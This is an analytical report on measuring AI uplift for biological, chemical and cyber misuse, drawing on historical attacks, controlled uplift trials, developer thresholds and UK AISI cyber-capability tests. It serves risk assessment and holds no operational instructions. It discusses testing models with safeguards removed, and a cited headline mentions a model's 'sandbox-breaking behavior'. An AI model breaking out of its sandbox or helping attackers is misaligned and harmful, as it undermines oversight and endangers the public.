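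Nobody has an exact figure for the damage. In a statement quoted by CNN (2018), the White House said it ran to billions of dollars across Europe, Asia and the Americas. The victims included the drugmaker Merck, the delivery company FedEx and the food company Mondelez. The shipping company Maersk alone lost up to $300 million.

Axios also cited an estimate by the security company ESET that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine. If ESET was measuring financial losses, Maersk's loss must fit within the other 20%, so the total would be at least $1.5 billion. But ESET may have been counting infected computers, and then the calculation doesn't work. Another estimate put the cost to companies at more than $1.2 billion, and an often-quoted figure for the total is $10 billion.

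These figures differ by a factor of about eight, but that hardly matters for a baseline. All of them are above $1 billion and far below OpenAI's "hundreds of billions", since even $10 billion is only 5% of $200 billion.

The Russian military did at least $1 billion of damage with NotPetya, so a cyberattack on that scale is not new for a state. A scenario in which a military intelligence service causes $1 billion in losses is not net new just because it involves an AI model. The scenario would have to include something the Russian military had not already managed, such as doing the same damage on a much smaller budget. Even then, a developer would have no figure for comparison, because the public record does not show what NotPetya cost to prepare or how long the preparation took.

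NotPetya is not evidence of what the three people with basic computing training in the earlier break-in example could do. It doesn't even show that the same military could repeat the result whenever it wanted. The White House described the attack as part of an effort to destabilise Ukraine, so much of the damage elsewhere may have been accidental. One success proves that an outcome is possible, but to estimate a success rate, an assessor also needs to know how many similar attempts did less damage.

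### The cases against today's harm levels

The table compares the cases with the definition in *California SB 53* (2025) and with OpenAI's definition of severe harm in its Preparedness Framework.

| Case | Result | California: over 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | OpenAI: thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | What it proves |
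|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | 5 dead, 17 ill | Not by casualties | No | Some actor could do it, on a small scale |
| Aum, chemical, 1995 | 13 dead, over 5,500 injured | Very probably | Only if over a third of the injuries were grave | A rich group with trained staff could do it |
| Aum, biological, 1990–1993 | No known victims | No | No | One rich group failed |
| Soviet programme, up to 1990 | Tested weapons, no known attack | Capacity far above | Capacity probably above | A state could prepare it on a catastrophic scale |
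| NotPetya, 2017 | Billions of dollars | Yes, if enough of the losses count as property damage | No | A state could do billions in damage |

The subway attack is the most borderline case, because the total of 5,500 includes injuries of every severity. With 13 deaths, it meets the Californian threshold if at least 38 of the injured (0.7%) had serious injuries. It meets OpenAI's threshold, taking "thousands" to mean at least 2,000, if at least 1,987 (36%) had grave injuries. OpenAI's separate governance framework counts deaths but not injuries, and 13 deaths is well short of its threshold of 50.

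The cost of the anthrax letters is less certain than the number of casualties. The US Department of Justice mentions a $27 million bill for cleaning buildings on Capitol Hill. Two large mail centres also closed, one for more than two years and the other for more than three, which must have cost far more. Before comparing the total with the $1 billion figure, an assessor would have to find the bills for the mail centres and decide whether cleaning a building counts as repairing damage to property.

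NotPetya raises the same difficulty, because it clearly caused more than $1 billion in economic harm but a lawyer could dispute whether it meets the legal test. Fortune (2018) reported that Maersk spent its $300 million on replacing tens of thousands of computers and servers, which sounds like property damage. Axios described the same sum as a loss from an incident that closed ports, and lost business may not count as property under the Californian definition.

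None of the cases proves that a novice could carry out such an attack. OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds for known weapons both concern people with a basic technical background, so the cases leave a gap in the evidence about the people those thresholds cover. The gap is consistent with the view that novices could not carry out such attacks without AI, but it doesn't establish that view, because there are few known attempts by novices.

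### Mistakes in reading the record

Even if one person sent the anthrax letters, that doesn't show that most people could do the same alone. If Ivins sent them, nobody helped him on those nights, but he had decades of training and the use of an army laboratory. It is more useful to ask how many other people had the same training and access, and the Justice Department concluded that very few did.

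The opposite mistake is to treat a failure as proof that something can't be done. If groups like Aum each have a 10% chance of success, an assessor should expect any one of them to fail, even though ten such groups would produce one success on average. If each group succeeds with probability p, the chance that n independent groups all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 10%, it takes 29 failures in a row to bring that chance below 5%. Bleek counts only two known non-government efforts to make and spread biological weapons of this kind, Aum's and the anthrax letters, and the letters killed people. Aum's many releases don't count as many independent failures, since the same people probably repeated the same mistakes.

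Some failures also never enter the record, so any count of past attempts is probably too low. Nobody outside Aum recognised the cult's biological attacks at the time. After one release, neighbours complained about the smell and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. If the cult had stopped before 1995, historians might never have heard of its biological programme.

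The number of attacks depends as much on how many people want to attack as on how many are capable of it, so a small number doesn't show that few people are capable. Two countries could each have one attempt every ten years even if one had far more capable people, as long as a smaller share of them wanted to attack.

| | People able to attack | Share of them who try each year | Attempts per year | Attempts per year if AI makes 9,900 more people able |
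|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | About 0.2 |
| Country B | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 10 |

The two histories look identical, but a model that gave the ability to the same number of new people in each country would roughly double the attempts in country A and multiply them by 100 in country B. An assessor who looked only at past attacks could not tell the two countries apart. The Soviet Union is a real example of ability without a known attack, and Aum's biological programme is an example of the reverse.

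The table also leaves out that intent can depend on whether people think they can succeed. After his followers' repeated failures, Aum's leader decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. People who think they can't build a weapon may never try, so a model that made success look realistic could increase the number who try as well as the number who succeed. History before AI can't show how large that effect would be.

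Old cases also need adjusting for the tools available at the time. Aum's biologists worked in the early 1990s, when most people had no access to the internet. By 2021 a similar group could have found far more information and training without any AI. Suppose an attack has four steps, and a group in 1993 had a 40% chance of completing each one. Its chance of completing all four was 0.4⁴, or about 3%. If ordinary progress raised the chance for each step to 60% by 2021, the overall chance rose to about 13%. If a new model then raises the chance for each step to 70%, the overall chance becomes about 24%. The model adds 11 percentage points to the 2021 chance, but a comparison with 1993 would make it seem to add 21.

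Changes in defences distort the comparison in the other direction. Laboratories may have tightened access to dangerous material since 2001, and companies have had years to protect themselves against attacks like NotPetya. An attack that a state or an insider once carried out might be harder today without AI. An assessor should therefore date every entry and list what has since changed for attackers and defenders before deciding that an old attack still shows what people can do.

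## Measuring uplift on known biological and chemical threats

None of the four historical cases shows what a novice could do without AI. Researchers can test this with a controlled uplift trial, in which similar groups attempt the same task, one with a model and one without. In some trials, AI has greatly improved the plans people write. But in the largest trial in a real laboratory, researchers found no clear increase in the number of people who finished the work.

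### How a controlled trial works

The researchers start by recruiting people who resemble the actor in the threat scenario. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) accepted only people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main laboratory skills they were testing. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) required participants in their biological and chemical groups to have passed at least one relevant college course but not finished a degree in the subject. They reasoned that people with no training could not act on a model's advice and that skilled people could manage without it.

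These limits affect which threshold a trial can inform. A biology graduate has the kind of background that Anthropic describes in its threshold for known weapons, but would have been too qualified to join Gupta and colleagues' biological group.

The researchers then randomly assign participants to two groups. One group gets the baseline, usually the internet without AI, and the other gets the same tools plus the model. Random assignment evens out talent and motivation between the groups, on average. The model should be a version without safeguards, since refusals would make it look less useful than it would be to an attacker who had bypassed the safeguards. However, Anthropic noticed in 2026 that even a version with its safeguards removed occasionally refused a task or did it badly.

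Both groups work on the same proxy task, which resembles part of the scenario but can't hurt anyone. Some researchers ask for a written plan, and others set safe laboratory work and measure what the participants produce. The people scoring the results should not know who had the model. Hong and colleagues, for instance, mixed the two groups' samples before anyone assessed them.

The last step is to compare the scores and work out whether luck could explain the difference. Suppose 3 of 30 people succeed with the internet alone and 6 of 30 succeed with the model. The success rate has doubled, but even if the model made no difference, chance would put the group using it at least three successes ahead about one time in four. Statisticians call this probability a P value, and researchers usually treat a result as significant only if its P value is below 5%. With 300 people in each group and the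 same success rates, the P value would be well below 0.1%.

### Trials of written plans

Two well-known trials from 2024 found little uplift. RAND, an American research organisation, had 15 small teams plan a biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using AI models from summer 2023. The two sets of plans did not differ significantly in viability (P = 0.64), according to a summary of earlier trials by Gupta and colleagues. OpenAI tested 50 experts and 50 students with and without GPT-4 and found at most a mild benefit, which was not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Both trials used models that are now several generations old.

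Anthropic found a larger effect in 2025, when it tested Claude Opus 4. *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), from the campaign group Future of Life Institute, describes the design. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, while another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of key steps.

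Participants with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without it, according to Gupta and colleagues' summary. For Sonnet 4, a smaller model that Anthropic tested at the same time, the ratio was 1.70. The summary lists no significance test for either figure. In groups this small, one person can noticeably change the average. If nine people score 20 and a tenth scores 80, the average is 26, which is 30% higher than if all ten had scored 20.

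Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for Opus 4 without concluding that the model had definitely crossed its threshold. It did so as a precaution, because it could no longer confidently rule out uplift for people with basic scientific backgrounds based on its evaluations. A small trial can justify that precaution, which required only reasonable doubt about the model's safety, but it would be poor evidence for a precise claim about how much the model helps.

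### Why ratios can mislead

A ratio such as 2.53 is easy to misread because its meaning depends on how often people succeed without the model. These invented figures compare two tasks.

| | Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio | Absolute change | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | 1% | 2.5% | 2.5 | 1.5 points | 15 |
| Easier task | 40% | 60% | 1.5 | 20 points | 200 |

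If p₀ is the success rate without the model and p₁ the rate with it, the ratio is p₁/p₀ and the absolute change is p₁ − p₀. When N people attempt the task, the model adds N(p₁ − p₀) successes. The hard task has the larger ratio, but the model adds more than 13 times as many successes on the easier one. A developer that published only the ratios would make its model appear to help most with the hard task.

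The smaller absolute change can be the more dangerous one. If each success at the hard task killed 10,000 people and each success at the easier task killed 100, the 15 extra successes would cause 150,000 deaths and the 200 would cause 20,000. An assessor therefore needs the success rates with and without AI, and an estimate of the harm per success. The ratio is still useful for showing how much the expected harm from a group grows if the number of attempts and the harm per success stay the same.

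Ratios are also unreliable when hardly anyone succeeds without AI. If one person in 50 succeeds with the internet and two in 50 succeed with the model, the ratio of 2 depends on a single person. If nobody succeeds with the internet, the ratio can't be calculated.

Another problem with the figures for Opus 4 is that they compare scores on a plan rather than rates of success. Suppose the average score is 10 without a model and 25 with it, a ratio of 2.5. If the graders add 20 points of questions that everybody answers correctly, the averages become 30 and 45. The ratio drops to 1.5, even though the model is just as helpful and the difference is still 15 points. Two trials with different marking schemes can therefore produce very different ratios for the same amount of help.

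### A trial in a real laboratory

A good plan is of little use to somebody who can't carry it out, so the research organisation Active Site tested whether people could do the laboratory work. Hong and colleagues describe the trial, which ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. It involved 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who each had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus. Three of the tasks formed the core of the process.

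All participants could use search engines, videos and textbooks. Half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous requests. The researchers blocked AI for the other half, including AI answers in search results. They gave nobody a protocol, so participants had to work out the methods and materials themselves.

| Result | Internet only | Internet and AI | Uncertainty |
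|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | Ratio 0.79, plausible range 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 55.3% | 68.8% | P = 0.059 |
| The same task, regular attenders only | 62.5% | 79.7% | P = 0.025 |

On the main measure, the group with AI did slightly worse, but the difference is far too small to support a conclusion. The result for growing cells is more suggestive, because people with AI finished about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. The figure for regular attenders is statistically significant on its own, but the researchers calculated several such figures, and one in 20 would appear significant by chance even if AI had no effect.

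Hong and colleagues also combined the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing that few people had finished. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of completing a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Applied to the internet group's results, that ratio would raise success at growing cells from 55% to about 79%, but completion of the core sequence from 6.6% to only about 9.4%.

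The trial was much less sensitive than the researchers had planned. They had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, but far fewer did. That left the trial with, by their calculation, only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The trial is therefore good evidence against an increase as large as they had expected, but weak evidence against a doubling of the odds.

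AI also seems to have helped people who did not finish. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. Some of these people might have finished with more time, or they might have got stuck at the same difficult step as everyone else.

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the companies that made these models, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the design. The researchers also registered their main measure in advance, which would have made it hard to pick a favourable one afterwards.

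### Why a good plan may still fail

AI models do far better on written tests than these novices did in the laboratory. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that the leading models score about 52% on a test of practical virology questions, compared with about 22% for experts. According to the paper, models help a great deal with information and substantially with design, but their effect on the whole chain of steps is low and uncertain, and does not rise steadily with each new model.

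The behaviour of Active Site's participants helps to explain the difference. The models gave them usable instructions for growing cells, but often gave wrong answers on a task that required more precise analysis. A novice may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Participants who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some techniques are easier to learn by watching.

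When experts and non-experts tested Claude Mythos 5.1 in 2026, Anthropic also noticed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its mistakes, while others carried them into their plans. Some quantities were wrong by a factor of ten or more. The difference between users suggests that a model can be more useful to someone with moderate training than to a novice, even though the novice has more to learn.

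An average score can hide this kind of mistake. *RSP Evaluations* summarizes Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model from 2026. In one virology trial, the average score rose from 0.27 without AI to 0.68 with the model, a ratio of about 2.5, which is almost the same as for Opus 4. But the plans written with Mythos Preview still contained an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for plans written with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6.

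Suppose that a single critical failure ruins a plan and that failures occur independently and at random. If plans have an average of m failures, the share with none is e⁻ᵐ. That share would be about 0.14% for plans written with Opus 4.6 and 1.4% for plans written with Mythos Preview. The share of workable plans would be ten times higher with the newer model, but nearly 99% of the plans written with it would still fail. Real failures are probably not independent, because a skilled person avoids many at once, so the best participants may do much better than this calculation suggests.

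Biologists often call what the novices lacked tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people gain through practice and find hard to write down. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, dispute that the need for tacit knowledge is much of a barrier. They argue that safety assessments that assume it is create a false sense of security, and cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who did complex chemical work to build a bomb.

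The Norwegian case is good evidence that amateurs can sometimes do difficult practical work. It is weaker evidence about biology, where people can rely less on written instructions, as Danzig argued about Aum Shinrikyo. Active Site's trial supports both points to some extent. More than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be much harder, but very few completed the whole core sequence.

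### How much uplift is enough

After a trial measures the difference between two groups, someone must decide whether it is large enough to matter. In its 2025 brief on biosafety thresholds, the Frontier Model Forum found that six developers used versions of the same test, which is whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other resources. A model can meet this test by reducing the expertise, resources or time such people need to create a known threat.

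The Forum does not give a figure for "significantly". It acknowledges that companies have to use their own judgement, which makes their results hard to compare, and suggests that they agree on a definition. It also advises developers to combine evidence on several difficult stages, including planning, acquiring materials and solving practical problems, rather than rely on any single evaluation. Even then, the Forum thinks that meeting the test should mainly lead to further assessment or stronger safeguards, because information alone may not get somebody a laboratory or dangerous materials.

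Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked on the study for Amazon, replace the adjective with numbers. In their threshold exceedance method, researchers fix a rule before they collect data, so they can't adjust it to suit the results. In their demonstration trial, 527 participants or teams planned attacks meant to harm at least 100 people or, in the nuclear scenario, planned to smuggle material for a weapon. In the biological and chemical scenarios, the attacker was a single person with $7,500.

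For each type of weapon, the researchers formed three groups. The first spent six hours writing a plan using the internet and returned on another day to improve it with an AI model. The second only wrote a plan using the internet, and the third used the model from the start. Experts who did not know which plans had involved AI scored every stage for accuracy, completeness and chance of success.

The researchers call the uplift material if at least one of these measures passes all of the following tests:

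- New plans written with the model score higher than new plans written without it, and revised plans score higher than their original versions.
- Both improvements are statistically significant at the 5% level, after a correction for the number of measures.
- Both improvements equal at least 10% of the scale, which is 10 percentage points for a probability.

By this rule, the model gave material uplift only for radiological weapons, not for biological or chemical ones. In the chemical scenario, participants used it to improve the practical, non-scientific parts of plans they had already written, but the improvement was too small to count as material uplift.

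The rule uses absolute changes, which avoids the problem with ratios but can miss large relative increases in the risk of rare outcomes. If a model raised the chance of an attack with at least 100 casualties from 1% to 10%, the risk would be ten times higher, but the increase of nine percentage points would be too small to count as material. A lower minimum change might work better for the most harmful outcomes, although researchers would need a larger trial to detect smaller changes.

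The comparison of revised plans also had no control group that revised without AI, so it can't separate the model's effect from that of four more hours of work. The lack of a control group makes the model look more helpful than it was. That doesn't undermine the finding of no material uplift in biology and chemistry, but it would make a positive result harder to trust.

Gupta and colleagues add further tests and conclude that a model gives uplift overall only if it passes all of them. In one, experts judge whether the model's instructions are as good as an expert's. In another, the researchers compare the experts' estimates of success with a database of past plots.

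| | Biological | Chemical |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with AI rated expert-level or better for instruction | 19% | 69% |
| Estimated chance of delivering the weapon | 7% | 11% |
| Past plots in which attackers used the weapon | 26% | 55% |
| Estimated chance of at least 100 casualties | 2.6% | 11% |
| Past plots with at least 100 casualties | None (limit set at 4%) | 3% |
| Material uplift | No | No |

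The chemical results show that expert-level answers do not necessarily produce uplift. Experts gave 69% of the plans the higher rating, but the participants' plans were not materially better than those of people using the internet. Some of the information was probably available to both groups, and some participants may not have been able to use the model's answers.

The estimates of success are uncertain because nobody carried out the plans. In the chemical scenario, the technical experts gave an 11% chance of delivering the weapon and the same chance of causing at least 100 casualties, which implies that nearly every delivered weapon would cause that many. In the database, attackers used a chemical weapon in 214 plots and caused at least 100 casualties in 11 of them, or about 5%. The experts may have overestimated how much harm an attack would do, though not all the plots in the database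 were attempts to cause mass casualties.

### What developers have reported about newer models

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The company treated the model as having crossed its threshold for known weapons. It judged that the model fell short of the threshold for novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

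Anthropic now assumes that its strongest models can help with known weapons, so it has less reason to keep measuring how much they help. For Mythos 5.1, released in September, the company said it was difficult to be fully confident that the model met this threshold but "conservatively" treated it as if it did. Anthropic's assessment therefore concentrated on whether the model could replace or greatly speed up expert researchers, as MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out. The company may also skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier. This approach is cautious, but it leaves outsiders with little recent evidence of how much the models help novices.

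The newer tests also rely more on opinion. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked experts to rate uplift on a scale from 0 (no more useful than a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The median rating in biology was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Because there were only three chemists and no comparison group worked without the model, these ratings are better evidence of the range of expert opinion than of the size of the effect.

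In another exercise, five teams, each pairing a biologist who had a doctorate with a specialist in using AI, worked to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Teams without a plant disease specialist did almost as well as teams with one, and the graders could not reliably tell them apart. This suggests that AI can make up for missing expertise. But every team had the model, so Anthropic could not measure how well the same people would have done without it.

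Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Such opinions may be unreliable. Over the eight weeks of Active Site's trial, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people who had it became less convinced that it did.

Participants using Mythos 5.2, released in November, had 16 hours, or about two working days. Anthropic asked graders how long the work would have taken without the model, and they estimated 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, according to the system card that Mowshowitz quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. These estimates are for skilled teams, and no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model fell short of the threshold for novel weapons but wanted Anthropic to say what result would have crossed it.

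Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covers all of its models up to 15 July. The company rates the risk from both known and novel weapons as low, as reported in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The low rating for known weapons depends on safeguards such as filters and security, so it is not evidence that the models provide little uplift. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the company's decision to assess both its total risk and the risk it adds to that from other developers.

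The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in 2025 that some models were better than experts with doctorates at solving laboratory problems. This result compares models with experts, so it does not measure uplift. The institute was one of three outside groups that tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Outside testing is valuable because a developer has an interest in the result.

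### Time, motivation and old results

Real attackers could work for much longer than participants in a trial. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic's threshold when it tested Opus 4 in May 2025 described people with funding and up to a year to spend. Participants in Anthropic's trial had two days. Even Active Site's trial allowed at most 156 hours, and participants were not supposed to study the subject at home.

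More time could raise or lower the measured uplift. People using only the internet might catch up, which would mean a short trial overstates how much the model helps. Or people with AI might get past obstacles where the others give up, which would widen the gap. Researchers could investigate this by recording progress every week, as Active Site's data partly allow, and by running some trials for several months.

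Participants' motivation also differs from an attacker's. Active Site paid its participants by the hour, plus a bonus for finishing the study, but 25 of the 153 left early or missed too many sessions. An attacker committed to the goal might persist for longer, while one who fears arrest might stop sooner. Participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain the materials or combine the separate tasks into one project. Their success rates therefore don't measure the chance that a novice would complete a real attack.

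Finally, a result can be out of date by the time it is published. Active Site finished its trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. In a September 2026 Associated Press story carried by the broadcaster WDBO, Anthropic said its 2025 models had been well below the level needed to meaningfully help sophisticated users. Its June 2026 judgement of Mythos 5 was very different. An assessor who cites a trial should give its date and name the models tested, and should not use a 2025 finding of little uplift to clear a model released a year later.

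## Measuring cost and time savings in cyberattacks

The biology trials tested whether novices could do something they couldn't do before. With cyberattacks, somebody can usually carry out the attack already and will often sell it as a service. Many gangs, for example, rent ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of about 20% of each ransom for the makers' share.

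AI therefore mostly changes how much an attack costs, how fast it is and how many attacks one group can carry out. This is why Meta's cyber scenarios compare cost and time. The "net new" test is also hardest to apply to cyberattacks, because the result depends on how much money or time AI saves.

### Finding the expensive stages

A research team at Google DeepMind proposed a way to measure such savings. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, argue that the main danger is a collapse in the cost of work that used to be expensive, slow or dependent on rare skills. Those costs have kept complex attacks in the hands of well-funded groups. The method has four steps:

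1. Collect a "basket" of typical attacks, much as statisticians track a basket of goods to measure inflation. The team drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in attacks and settled on seven types.
2. Divide each attack into stages and find the expensive ones.
3. Test the AI model on tasks that resemble the expensive stages. Record how long it takes, how often it succeeds, how much expertise the user needs and whether it can repeat the work on many targets.
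4. Combine the results into a score for how much the model could lower the cost of attacks.

A hypothetical attack shows why the second step matters. Researching the target costs 10 units, preparing the tools costs 70 and carrying out the attack costs 20.

| What AI makes ten times cheaper | Research | Preparation | Execution | Total | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 70 | 20 | 100 | – |
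| Research | 1 | 70 | 20 | 91 | 9% |
| Preparation | 10 | 7 | 20 | 37 | 63% |
| Research and preparation | 1 | 7 | 20 | 28 | 72% |

If a stage accounts for a share s of an attack's total cost and AI makes that stage k times cheaper, the attacker saves s(1 − 1/k) of the total. The saving can never exceed s, so if research is 10% of the total cost, even free research would save only 10%. A developer could truthfully report that its model made research ten times cheaper when the total cost of the attack had fallen by only 9%.

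AI can also change which stage costs the most. Once it has made research and preparation cheaper, execution accounts for 20 of the remaining 28 units, or 71%. An assessor who tested only preparation because it was once the largest cost would miss the next big saving, in execution.

### What real attacks would cost to repeat

To find the expensive stages, Rodriguez and colleagues chose 13 major attacks since 2010, including NotPetya. They asked ten security experts at Google to estimate the days of work and direct expenses that a colleague of median skill would need for each stage to repeat the attack without AI. The team converted the days into money at $500,000 a year and called a stage a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

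| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the tools | 9 of 13 | 36% |
| Researching the target | 7 of 13 | 19% |
| Achieving the final goal | 5 of 13 | 18% |
| The other four stages together | – | 28% |

At these averages, making preparation ten times cheaper would save about 32% of the cost of an attack, and doing the same for research would save about 17%.

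The estimates fill a gap in the historical record, since attackers don't publish their budgets. But they are opinions, and only one or two experts estimated the cost of each attack. The experts also worked from a detailed description of what the attackers had done, so their figures probably leave out much of the time spent on failed ideas. A single case can also distort an average. The estimated cost of the final stage averaged $525,000 with the 2020 SolarWinds attack included and $16,500 without it.

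The savings also depend on the salary assumed for the attacker. Murray and colleagues assume that a Russian cyber professional earns about $30,000 a year. Suppose one stage of an attack requires 50 days of work and $20,000 of equipment. With 250 working days in a year, the work costs $100,000 at Google's rate and $6,000 at the Russian rate. A model that did all the work for free would cut the total cost of the stage by 83% at Google's rate, but by only 23% at the Russian rate. An assessor therefore has to choose the actor before looking for the expensive stage.

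Attacking many targets can reverse the result. If the attacker in the invented attack prepares the tools once and uses them on 50 targets, but has to repeat the research and execution for each one, the campaign costs 70 + 50 × 30 = 1,570 units. Making preparation ten times cheaper now saves 63 units, or 4%, while making research ten times cheaper saves 450, or 29%. Help with a routine task can therefore be worth much more to a gang that attacks many targets than to someone planning one elaborate attack.

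Time savings must be calculated separately, because people can work on two stages at once. If the units are days and a team does its research during the 70 days of preparation, the attack takes 90 days. Faster research then saves no time. Preparation that is ten times faster cuts the attack to 30 days, because the team still needs ten days for research.

Rodriguez and colleagues tried the method on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. It solved 11 of 50 challenges, but only 5 of the 40 of medium or high difficulty. They concluded that AI mainly gave attackers speed and scale and did not yet make breakthroughs possible. That conclusion was reasonable in early 2025 but is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The test also measured only how often the model succeeded, which doesn't establish how much time or money an attacker would save.

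### From a cheaper attack to more harm

To connect attackers' savings to the harm victims suffer, Murray and colleagues, several of them at the research organisation SaferAI, built models of nine kinds of attack, from amateur email fraud to espionage by leading states. Each model multiplies four quantities: the number of attacking groups, the attempts each group makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. The first two give the total number of attempts, so this is the usual formula for expected harm.

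One of the models covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. The researchers assumed that, without AI, 10 gangs would each make 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8m of damage per successful attack. That gives 128 successful attacks and $102m of damage a year.

Because the quantities multiply, modest increases in each can produce a large increase in damage. If AI raised the number of gangs, the attempts per gang and the chance of success by 20% each, the damage would rise by 73%, to $177m. Nobody in this example does anything new, and an assessor who examined only one of the increases might call it minor.

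For seven of the nine kinds of attack, expected harm was higher in the models with the AI of late 2025 than without it. In some cases this was because AI brought in more attackers, and in others because it made their attacks more likely to succeed.

The sizes of the increases are much less certain. For the ransomware model with late-2025 AI, the estimates run from $9m a year at the 5th percentile to $1.7bn at the 95th, a factor of about 200. Most of the estimates also came from simulated experts, an AI model answering as five different specialists. Nine human experts made estimates for the ransomware model too, and they expected far larger increases, some more than ten times as large. Expected harm fell for two kinds of attack, espionage by leading states and ransomware against large companies, but these falls may partly reflect how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty.

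Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the models' exact numbers, which seems right. The models are more useful for finding where people disagree. Two people arguing about whether AI makes ransomware "significantly" worse can use them to see whether they disagree about the number of gangs or the chance that an attack succeeds.

Cheaper attacks do more damage only if they lead to more attempts, more successes or bigger victims. In the ransomware model, a successful attack brings in $165,000 on average, counting the victims who refuse to pay. A gang that replaced its rented software with AI would save at most 20% of that, or $33,000, but the victim would still lose about $815,000.

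Attackers are likely to make more attempts when a saving makes new victims worth attacking. Suppose very small businesses pay an average of $5,000 after a successful attack. At a 6.4% chance of success, an attempt brings in $320 on average, so one that costs $1,000 loses money. If AI lowers the cost to $100, these businesses become profitable targets. The results from Murray and colleagues fit this pattern, with more gangs attacking small companies and little change for large ones.

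### What the UK's tests have measured

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has the most useful public measurements of how much skilled work an AI model can do by itself. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each of a set of security tasks, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, that length was 16 minutes.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that the length of cyber tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long they take an expert, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. That is almost a sixfold increase each year. Three months before making that estimate, the institute had put the doubling time at eight months, which is less than threefold a year. Two models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then exceeded even the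 faster trend. They did so well on the longest tasks, which take an expert up to 12 hours, that the test could no longer measure their abilities properly.

The tasks cover separate skills, so AISI also runs simulated company networks in which a model has to complete a whole attack. One has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. In the May results, Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

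AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a full-length attempt on this network cost about $85 with two slightly older Claude models, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. These are prices per attempt, whether or not the attack succeeded. GLM-5.2 typically stalled about a third of the way through, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse.

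An attacker cares about the cost per success, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the chance that it works. If an $85 attempt worked 60% of the time, each success would cost about $142. Assuming 2,000 working hours a year, twenty hours of an expert's time costs $5,000 at Google's rate and $300 at the Russian rate. The same model would save 97% for an attacker who pays Google's rate and 53% for one who pays the Russian rate.

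AISI compared prices more fairly by using tasks that both models in a pair always solved. At the developers' advertised rates, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released about five months later, cost $0.28, a drop of 98%. Anyone can download DeepSeek V4-Pro.

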